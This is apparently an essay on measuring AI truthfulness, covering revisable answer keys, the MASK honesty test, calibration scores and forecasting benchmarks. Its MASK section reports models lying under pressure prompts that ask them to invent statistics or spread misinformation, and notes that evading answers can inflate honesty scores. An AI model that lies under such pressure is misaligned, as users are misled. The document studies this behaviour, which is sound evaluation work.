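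*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the answer key revisable through a procedure called **audit-then-score**. Each label comes with a written rationale. When a model under test disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another model, compares the two rationales and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The evaluator then scores the model against the revised key.

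Huang and colleagues tried this on claims from long research reports written by AI systems. Specialists with PhD-level training checked reports in their own fields. Among the claims, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be right or wrong, mostly real sentences into which they had inserted an error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they audited the verdicts of three successively stronger AI systems.

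In a breakdown whose totals match the first round of auditing, the specialists corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI verdict on 22.4% of the hidden claims, and a wrong AI verdict misled them on 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the specialist and the AI system were both wrong and the error survived. A process that starts from disagreement cannot find such errors. Most of the hidden claims also contain a planted mistake, so accuracy on naturally occurring claims may be different.

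Huang and colleagues also tested their own fact-checking system on existing benchmarks. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. They then examined the disagreements, attributed many to faulty labels, and raised the system's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. This suggests that many apparent errors by strong models are really errors in the labels. But an audit limited to disagreements can only raise the score, because it misses cases where the system and the label are both wrong.

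Another risk is that repeated revisions will fit the key to the tendencies of the models that proposed them. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever revisions exceed 5% of the labels. The expert time required seems to be less of an obstacle. The project took over 400 hours of expert work, but about two thirds of the experts' time on the test set went to the original labels, which any expert-made key would need.

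Audit-then-score would have let the 1543 chatbot submit its astronomical evidence, but an auditor who trusted the Pope over observation would have rejected it. Huang and colleagues' system also checks claims against existing literature and cannot run new experiments, so although it can correct an answer key that is out of date with published evidence, it cannot detect when the literature itself is wrong.

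### Settled questions and hidden methods

Test designers need an answer key, so they choose questions with settled answers, and the scores don't cover questions on which informed people disagree. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a newer set of tests from Google, includes a section on recall. Its questions use only facts that do not change or that the question ties to a date, and Wikipedia must support every answer. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that no model had reached 70% on the tests as a whole.

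Even for settled matters, it is uncertain how well a factual score predicts accuracy beyond the questions tested. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether models that improve on short questions also become more accurate in long answers. If a model asserts falsehoods about settled matters because it reasons badly or repeats popular myths, it is reasonable to expect that it will do no better on open ones. That inference is much weaker when the errors come from never having read an obscure fact, since a model can reason carefully and still lack that knowledge.

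The objection by He and colleagues that outcome scores do not show how a model reached its answers applies especially to the current factual tests. Haas and colleagues classified only 3.7% of SimpleQA Verified questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as requiring more than one step. Almost all the rest require only recall. A high score on SimpleQA Verified or the recall section of FACTS therefore shows little about how a model weighs evidence. Accuracy tests can do better, for example by supplying new documents with conflicting evidence and scoring the model's conclusion.

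### Separating false beliefs from lies

A model may give a wrong answer because it holds a false belief or because it says something it does not believe. Ren and colleagues designed MASK to distinguish these two cases. Each item concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has three steps.

1. The evaluator gives the model a pressure prompt, a realistic task that creates a reason to state a falsehood. The answer is the model's *statement*.
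2. In neutral prompts, the evaluator asks about the same proposition three times, with two further indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. Consistent answers count as the model's *belief*.
3. A language model reads off what each answer implies about the proposition. If the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied. If the belief contradicts the ground truth, the model is inaccurate.

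*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the pressure prompts, including requests to invent statistics, spread misinformation and continue a draft that contains falsehoods. For one type of prompt, the evaluator supplies the facts in the prompt and skips the questions about the model's beliefs.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63% of items, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. No model they reported was clearly honest on more than 46% of items, although highly capable models tended to have accurate beliefs on over 70%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The separation between accuracy and honesty matters more, because it shows that a rising score on a factual benchmark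 is no evidence that models have become more honest.

The lie rate does not require an answer key, because it compares two outputs of the same model. It does depend on the language model that interprets the answers, and the automated results agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150. MASK also has an abstention problem. Its honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and an evasive answer does not count as a lie, so a model that evaded every pressure prompt would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues report evasions separately, and comparisons of models on MASK should include that figure.

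## Scoring stated probabilities: calibration and resolution

Marking answers only as right or wrong discards most of the information in a stated probability. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and get the same 80 right. The first states 95% confidence in each right answer and 55% in each wrong one, while the second states 80% for every answer. They are equally accurate, but only the first model's stated confidence helps users decide which answers to check. Letting the models decline to answer recovers part of this information, because it shows whether a model's confidence is above or below some threshold, but not by how much. The Brier score, where lower is better, uses the whole probability and is 0.06 for the first model and 0.16 for the second.

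### Rewarding honest probabilities

A **scoring rule** turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is **proper** if a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes, and **strictly proper** if any other report gives a higher expected penalty.

Some natural scoring rules are not proper. One example is the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, which gives a 90% forecast a penalty of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. The Brier score squares that distance. The **logarithmic score** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.11 if the claim is true and 2.30 if it is false. The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true.

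| Reported probability | Distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the distance rule, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Under the other two rules, it does best by reporting 70%. For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows that this holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes *q* and reports *p*, its expected penalty is

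*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster's report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Raising the probability of a false claim from 99% to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998, but increases the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. A single false claim stated at 100% makes a model's average logarithmic score infinite. Models sometimes state 100%, so evaluators who use the logarithmic score have to cap probabilities below 100% first.

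A proper rule can encourage a model to give honest probabilities only if its developers trained it to minimise the score, or the prompt explains the score and asks for a good one. For example, in *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for each answer and the probability that it was right, without mentioning the Brier score. They accept that the replies may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. A proper rule is still useful in such a test because it does not favour models that exaggerate.

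### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes two qualities that an evaluator may want to see separately. To separate them, group the claims by stated probability. Let *p* be the probability stated for a group, *f* the share of its claims that prove true, *w* the group's share of all claims, and *b* the share of all claims that are true. Then

Brier score = Σ*w*(*p* − *f*)² − Σ*w*(*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

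The first term is the **calibration error**, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second is **resolution**, which measures how well the forecaster's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. The third is the **base uncertainty**, the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall share of true claims.

The split follows from the algebra above. The average penalty within a group is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), and the average of *f*(1 − *f*) over the groups is *b*(1 − *b*) minus the resolution.

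Two forecasters assign probabilities to the same 100 claims, half of which are true. The first gives every claim 50%. The second gives 90% to 50 of the claims, of which 40 are true, and 10% to the other 50, of which 10 are true.

| | Always 50% | 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17 |

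The second forecaster is less calibrated but much more useful, and its error is easy to correct. Anyone who has seen its record can read its 90% as 80% and its 10% as 20%, which lowers its score to 0.16. Relabelling would not help the first forecaster, because its reports don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Similar repairs work on language models. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used labelled answers to train a small network that converts a raw confidence score into a probability of being right. When they applied it to the answer probabilities of Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 64 percentage points to 6. The converted scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with right answers scoring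 higher 73.8% of the time before the conversion and 73.6% after.

When a model rates its own answers, each claim is "this answer is right", so *b* is the model's accuracy. Above 50% accuracy, a more accurate model therefore has lower base uncertainty and can get a lower Brier score without being any better at judging its own answers. The results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues show how much this matters. The last two columns are calculated from their published averages.

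| | Accuracy | Brier score | Base uncertainty | Brier score minus base uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | −0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | −0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | −0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | −0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | +0.120 |

A negative number in the last column means the stated probabilities scored better than using the model's average accuracy as the probability for every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Claude's depends less than Gemini's on accuracy and more on giving doubtful answers lower probabilities. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, did best on this measure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better if it had given every answer a probability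 of 55%.

### Expected calibration error

Most papers on language models summarise calibration with the **expected calibration error** (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins, usually ten, by stated confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It resembles the calibration term of the Brier score, but uses the size of each gap instead of its square.

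Because the ECE ignores resolution, it can rank models in the wrong order. In the example of the two forecasters, the one who always says 50% has an ECE of 0, while the better forecaster has an ECE of 0.10. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 with standard reasoning also had a better ECE than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.067 against 0.086) but a worse Brier score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues loosely call the model with the lowest Brier score the "best-calibrated", but by ECE the human volunteer was the best calibrated, at 0.053.

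The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a model states 72% for 50 answers, of which 31 are right (62%), and 78% for another 50, of which 44 are right (88%). A bin from 70% to 80% contains all 100 answers, with an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 75%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 75% raises the ECE to 0.10. Some papers use bins of equal width, some put an equal number of answers in each bin, and some add a separate bin for 100%. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced bins with a smoothed curve, the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grew from 0.017 to 0.056.

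Small samples make the ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% for five answers, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by an average of 13 percentage points, purely by chance. With 500 answers, the average difference is 1.4 points. These differences don't cancel between bins, because the ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error. An evaluator can estimate how much chance contributes by simulating a perfectly calibrated model that states the same probabilities, and using its ECE as a baseline.

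Errors in different subjects can also cancel. A model might state 80% confidence in every answer but be right 70% of the time in medicine and 90% in history. Its ECE on an equal mixture of the two would be zero, but a doctor who relied on its stated confidence would trust it too much.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on a hard version of a task and underconfident on an easy one. In their LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability, so the comparison does not depend on a small sample of deaths. For guesses within one year, the average confidence of 11 models was 34.2%, while the correct probability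 was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the correct probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task became easier, but by less than the correct probability did. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Because a test's difficulty partly determines whether a model appears overconfident, evaluators should report calibration separately by subject and difficulty.

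### Calibration before and after preference training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of calibration in language models, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to options closely matched how often those options were correct. Calibration improved with model size but also depended on the question format, and it was much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

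Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after preference training, which uses human judgements of replies to shape what a model produces. These models were badly miscalibrated, which did not surprise the researchers, because such training concentrates probability on the replies that earn the most reward. Changing the **temperature**, a setting that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities together, largely fixed the problem. They used a temperature of 2.5, which turns a 99% preference between two options into 86%. The same value worked on three different evaluations, which suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that a temperature change could not fix.

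More recent open models also become less well calibrated when they are trained to be assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after this training. On MMLU exam questions, the training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the ECE by 13.1 points and worsened the Brier score. Presenting the questions in chat format raised the ECE by another 2.7 points.

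These models also gave an answer a probability 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the conversation showed it as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Evaluators can reduce this bias by putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a probability.

Many current models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more overconfident during this stage as well. All the models it evaluated on mathematics had an ECE above 0.3.

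### Confidence in current models

Current models are usually overconfident on average, though how much depends heavily on the test. Michael and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Across all six, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easier sets, such as science trivia.

The largest calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* listed errors between 34 and 89 percentage points. Its measure is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale AI's February 2026 figures as 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46 for Claude Opus 4.6. In ConfidenceBench, the same two models had ECEs of about 9 and 7 points.

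The way Scale AI and its partners chose the questions is a better explanation for the gap than the difference in formula, which cannot produce one this large. They considered a question only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, and later models probably share some of those weaknesses. Errors in the answer key may add to the effect, because a model that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong. According to the encyclopedia article, an outside investigation suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

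*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which are among the newest models with published measurements, on financial questions that they had to answer from a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 98.5%, and was right 82.9% of the time. Its confidence varied so little that it gave users almost no help in finding the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. Its answers in the 90 to 100% bin had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, those figures were 93.5% and 88.9%.

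This evidence is weak. The test has only 41 questions, each asked three times. Claude Fable 5 stated a probability from 60% to 79% for just five answers in each condition, and it got four of them right (80%) in one condition and all five (100%) in the other. A later audit also found that the grading software had marked some correct answers wrong, which exaggerates overconfidence.

Studies disagree about whether reasoning before answering improves calibration. On LifeEval, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for six chat models, but the two groups differ in other ways too. ConfidenceBench makes a cleaner comparison by testing GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so extra reasoning seemed to help only up to the standard level.

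*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives contrary evidence. On questions from a prediction market, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the worst ECE of the models tested (0.395), and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best (0.120). But different companies make these two models, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a tentative finding that longer reasoning can raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy.

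Part of the disagreement may come from how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found that reasoning made answer probabilities less calibrated in most settings. When the researchers measured confidence by agreement between repeated samples, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons. A model that has already written "the answer must be C" will assign a high probability to C even if its reasoning was unsound, whereas new samples can reach a different conclusion.

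### Self-knowledge without inquiry

Good calibration and good resolution together are evidence that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. ConfidenceBench tests this with questions that a model cannot answer from general knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models usually stated about 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options. Recognising the limits of its knowledge is part of a model's truth-seeking, since a model that is sure of everything has no reason to investigate further.

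But a model can be calibrated without investigating anything, like the one that gave rain a 30% chance every day. It can even be calibrated while ignoring evidence from users. Suppose the deferential chatbot of 1543 gives a 5% probability to heliocentrism and to each of 19 other claims that the Church rejects. If exactly one of the 20 is true, the chatbot is perfectly calibrated on them, even if it would disregard any astronomical observation a user showed it.

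A model with well-placed confidence may still not respond sensibly to a challenge. *Certainty robustness* (2026) scored models on whether they stated more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and then challenged their answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, and its answers were stable when challenged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a positive score, but it was extremely susceptible to being told it was wrong.

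## Testing whether the model predicts the world

A model can recognise the limits of its knowledge even if it has learned everything it knows by rote. It can't answer questions about events later than its training data from memory, so it has to estimate a probability from what it knows or can look up. Once the outcome is known, the evaluator scores that probability, most often with the Brier score.

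Forecasting also resembles inquiry more than answering trivia questions does, because a forecaster has to find evidence, weigh it, and revise the estimate when news arrives.

### How live tests pose, date and score questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark made up entirely of questions whose answers are unknown when a model submits its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and each round now has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket where people bet on events or publish forecasts. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

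On a betting market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might cost 80 cents, which implies a probability of about 80%. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, uses ForecastBench's public code to work out how the benchmark uses these prices. The institute that runs the benchmark records the price ten days before forecasts are due and shows it to the forecasters. It scores a market question by subtracting the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error. If a model forecasts 70%, the market price implies 60% and the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.09, the market's is 0.16, and the score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price. The subtraction keeps forecasters from gaining an advantage by answering easy questions.

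The institute then converts average scores to the Brier Index. On this scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes all its questions from prediction markets. It adds 20 events a day, such as the NBA championship, and splits each into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Boston Celtics will win it. A search program gathers recent news and market prices and gives the same material to every model, so differences between scores reflect how models use evidence rather than how well they search. The models forecast at scheduled times before each event, and the paper reports their Brier scores, their calibration, and the return a bettor would have made by following each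 one. Many models were well calibrated, but as events drew near they took in new information more slowly than the markets did.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs live tournaments for bots, which are programs that developers build around one or more language models. In February 2026, it launched the FutureEval benchmark (Metaculus, 2026), which combines these tournaments with a leaderboard on which every model gets the same prompt. The main tournament repeats every four months, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Metaculus reports that 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in spring 2026.

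Tournament bots and entries on ForecastBench's main leaderboard may use search tools and several models at once, so a high rank in either reflects the performance of the whole system. To judge a single model, an evaluator should look at tests that hold the prompt or the evidence constant.

### Standings against human forecasters

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that people and bots can enter, and it gives the most points to forecasts that stay closest to the truth for longest. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than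 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15m between them.

The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, likened earlier tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

ForecastBench uses a stronger human standard, the forecasts of superforecasters, who have the best records in the field. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

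In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed a system from Cassi AI as the top AI entry. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, that probability was 14% to 16%. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

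*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
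| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals led every time, but chance could easily explain the last two leads. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could be better. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The best AI systems therefore seem about level with top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but a typical bot is probably well behind.

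Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its main objection is a good one. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone and with little updating, although they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Dominus adds that no AI entry answered the same questions as the humans. The comparison on market questions is indirect, because it compares how far each side beat the market on a different set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

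### Copying the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a market price, so they can do fairly well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. To show how much this matters, Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get on market questions by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The figures are for August 2026.

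| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the test models did barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. When given the price, they improved by about 16 points, but they would have done better by copying it. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have.

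Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date, which is harder to beat because it is ten days more recent. On this test, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of the 527 entries will beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters passed an uncorrected test. Dominus argues that skipping the correction is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

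A model that copies the market price is like the deferential chatbot of 1543, but it defers to a more reliable authority. It can reasonably use the price as evidence, as the superforecasters could. But a score that comes mostly from the price shows little about how the model weighs other evidence. Evaluators should therefore report how much more accurate a model's forecasts are than the price it saw, or run the test without prices. The same caution applies to Prophet Arena, which includes prices in the information it gives every model.

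### Traps in back-dated tests

Live tests are slow. A new ForecastBench entry appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, and questions about the next decade take a decade to resolve. While they wait, some researchers check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. Many others use a **back-test**, in which they give a model only information from before some past date and ask about events that have happened since. Startups also use back-tests to improve their bots, because they can rerun the same questions as often as they like.

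*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which answers leak into such tests. One is through the choice of questions. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have been confirmed by 2025, and a model that knows the date of the test can infer the answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw. Evaluators can avoid it by keeping only questions that could have been settled by the date of the test, whichever way they turned out.

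Questions that researchers generate from news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One set included a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set.

Search engines can also return information from after the cut-off date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result had a listed date of 14 January but mentioned the prize. The ranking of results can also leak information, because today's search engine may use later data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's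 virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Filters can remove pages that mention the outcome, but they cannot fix the ranking. A dated archive with a simple keyword search is safer, though it finds less.

A model's training may also have covered events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues accept that this may have been a guess, since people were already discussing a visit in October. Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by asking only about events after the model's release.

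Live tests avoid these leaks, but a skewed choice of questions can distort any forecasting test. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes live benchmarks for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which few decisions depend on.

The mix of questions also affects which forecaster ranks highest. Suppose half the questions are coin tosses and the other half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin tosses, has an average Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses instead of 0.25, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, although someone who needs warning of disasters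 would prefer the first.

Contests can reward gambling too. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that two parties are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who treats one party's victory as certain gets either 0 or 1. That averages 0.5, which is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If some entrants gamble on each side, a gambler always comes first. One tournament win, including the one in the Metaculus Cup, is therefore weaker evidence of skill than good results over several separate periods.

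Paleka and colleagues argue that good results on a back-test with these flaws could come from either a good forecaster or a model that found a shortcut. They do not claim that the flaws account for the published results.

### Forecasting and other kinds of judgement

Forecasting and research both require people to weigh conflicting evidence and consider that they may be wrong. If a model does this well when its predictions can be checked against events, we can reasonably expect some of the same care on questions that can never be checked this way.

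However, much of an AI system's advantage in forecasting may come from how much it can read. Telling the Future describes how one startup's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The writer thinks that language models generally have worse judgement than people, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed, because past frequencies and detailed analysis can often replace it. Replacing judgement is much harder in philosophy, because there is no record of how often moral theories of a given type have turned out to be true.

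A model that is good at one kind of forecast may not be good at another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Causal questions are even harder to score, because only one of the possible histories happens. Researchers at the institute are trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Humans and AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI progress for years.

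*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested about ten models with a range of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question) and measured their accuracy in forecasting and in academic review. Across prompts, the two accuracies had zero correlation. This is a reason for caution about inferring one from the other, but it doesn't show whether models that forecast well also tend to review papers well. The prompts also changed forecasting performance only slightly, with Brier scores between 0.215 and 0.235, so any correlation would have been hard to detect.

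An evaluator interested in research could narrow the gap by asking the model for forecasts about it, such as whether an experiment will replicate. Philosophy has few questions of this kind.

### Whether an answer helps someone else predict

A good answer to a question that will never resolve may still help people predict the answers to questions that will. For example, an account of heliocentrism should help an astronomer work out where Mars will be next month, while the statement that the Pope rejects heliocentrism will not. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, which describes software for running tests of this kind, calls the approach "world-in-the-loop".

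In the simplest version, an evaluator asks a predictor (a person or a second model) for the probability of an observable outcome, once without the tested model's answer and once with it. The **uplift** is the predictor's log score with the answer minus the score without it. Here the log score is the logarithmic score without its minus sign, so higher is better.

| The model's answer | Probability of the true outcome without it | With it | Uplift |
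|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.50 | 0.65 | ln(0.65/0.50) = 0.26 |
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.50 | 0.35 | ln(0.35/0.50) = −0.36 |

One case is weak evidence, because an answer can point the right way by luck. Suppose a model's answers always move the predictor from 50% to 65% on some outcome. If such outcomes happen 65% of the time, the average uplift is about 0.05. If they happen only half the time, the answers contain no information and the average uplift is about −0.05. Over many questions, a model therefore gains nothing by being vague and loses by sounding confident without good reason.

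Uplift also depends on the probability the predictor assigns to the true outcome before it sees the answer. If that probability is already 0.95, even a perfect answer can add only 0.05. A true answer therefore scores close to zero when it repeats information the predictor already had, and the same answer can score well with one predictor and badly with another.

The fellowship project behind *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tried a version of this test to detect writing too vague to be wrong. Its predictor models had to predict outside information relevant to a question, such as web search results, instead of future events. The attempt failed. Different predictor models agreed only to a limited extent, and the scores did not correlate with ratings on LMArena, where people compare two models' replies and vote for the one they prefer.

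LMArena ratings are a questionable standard for predictive value, because people may vote for a reply that is fluent or friendly but predicts nothing. A sound measure therefore need not match the ratings closely. Zero correlation is still surprising, since more capable models tend to win more votes and should also give more useful answers. The disagreement between predictors is a more serious problem. Some disagreement is expected because predictors have different information, but a score that depends mainly on the choice of predictor does not measure the answer.

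The researchers suspect that widespread token-level spurious correlations were the cause. A predictor assigns a higher probability to a passage after reading an answer that uses the same vocabulary, whether or not the answer's claims are true. Even if shared vocabulary raised the log probability of each token by only 0.01, a 300-token search result would gain 3 points, more than ten times the uplift of the helpful answer in the table. This explanation is plausible, but the essay doesn't report a test of it. An evaluator could test it by rewriting an answer to make the opposite claims in nearly the same words. If the uplift stayed the same, it came from the vocabulary rather than the claims.

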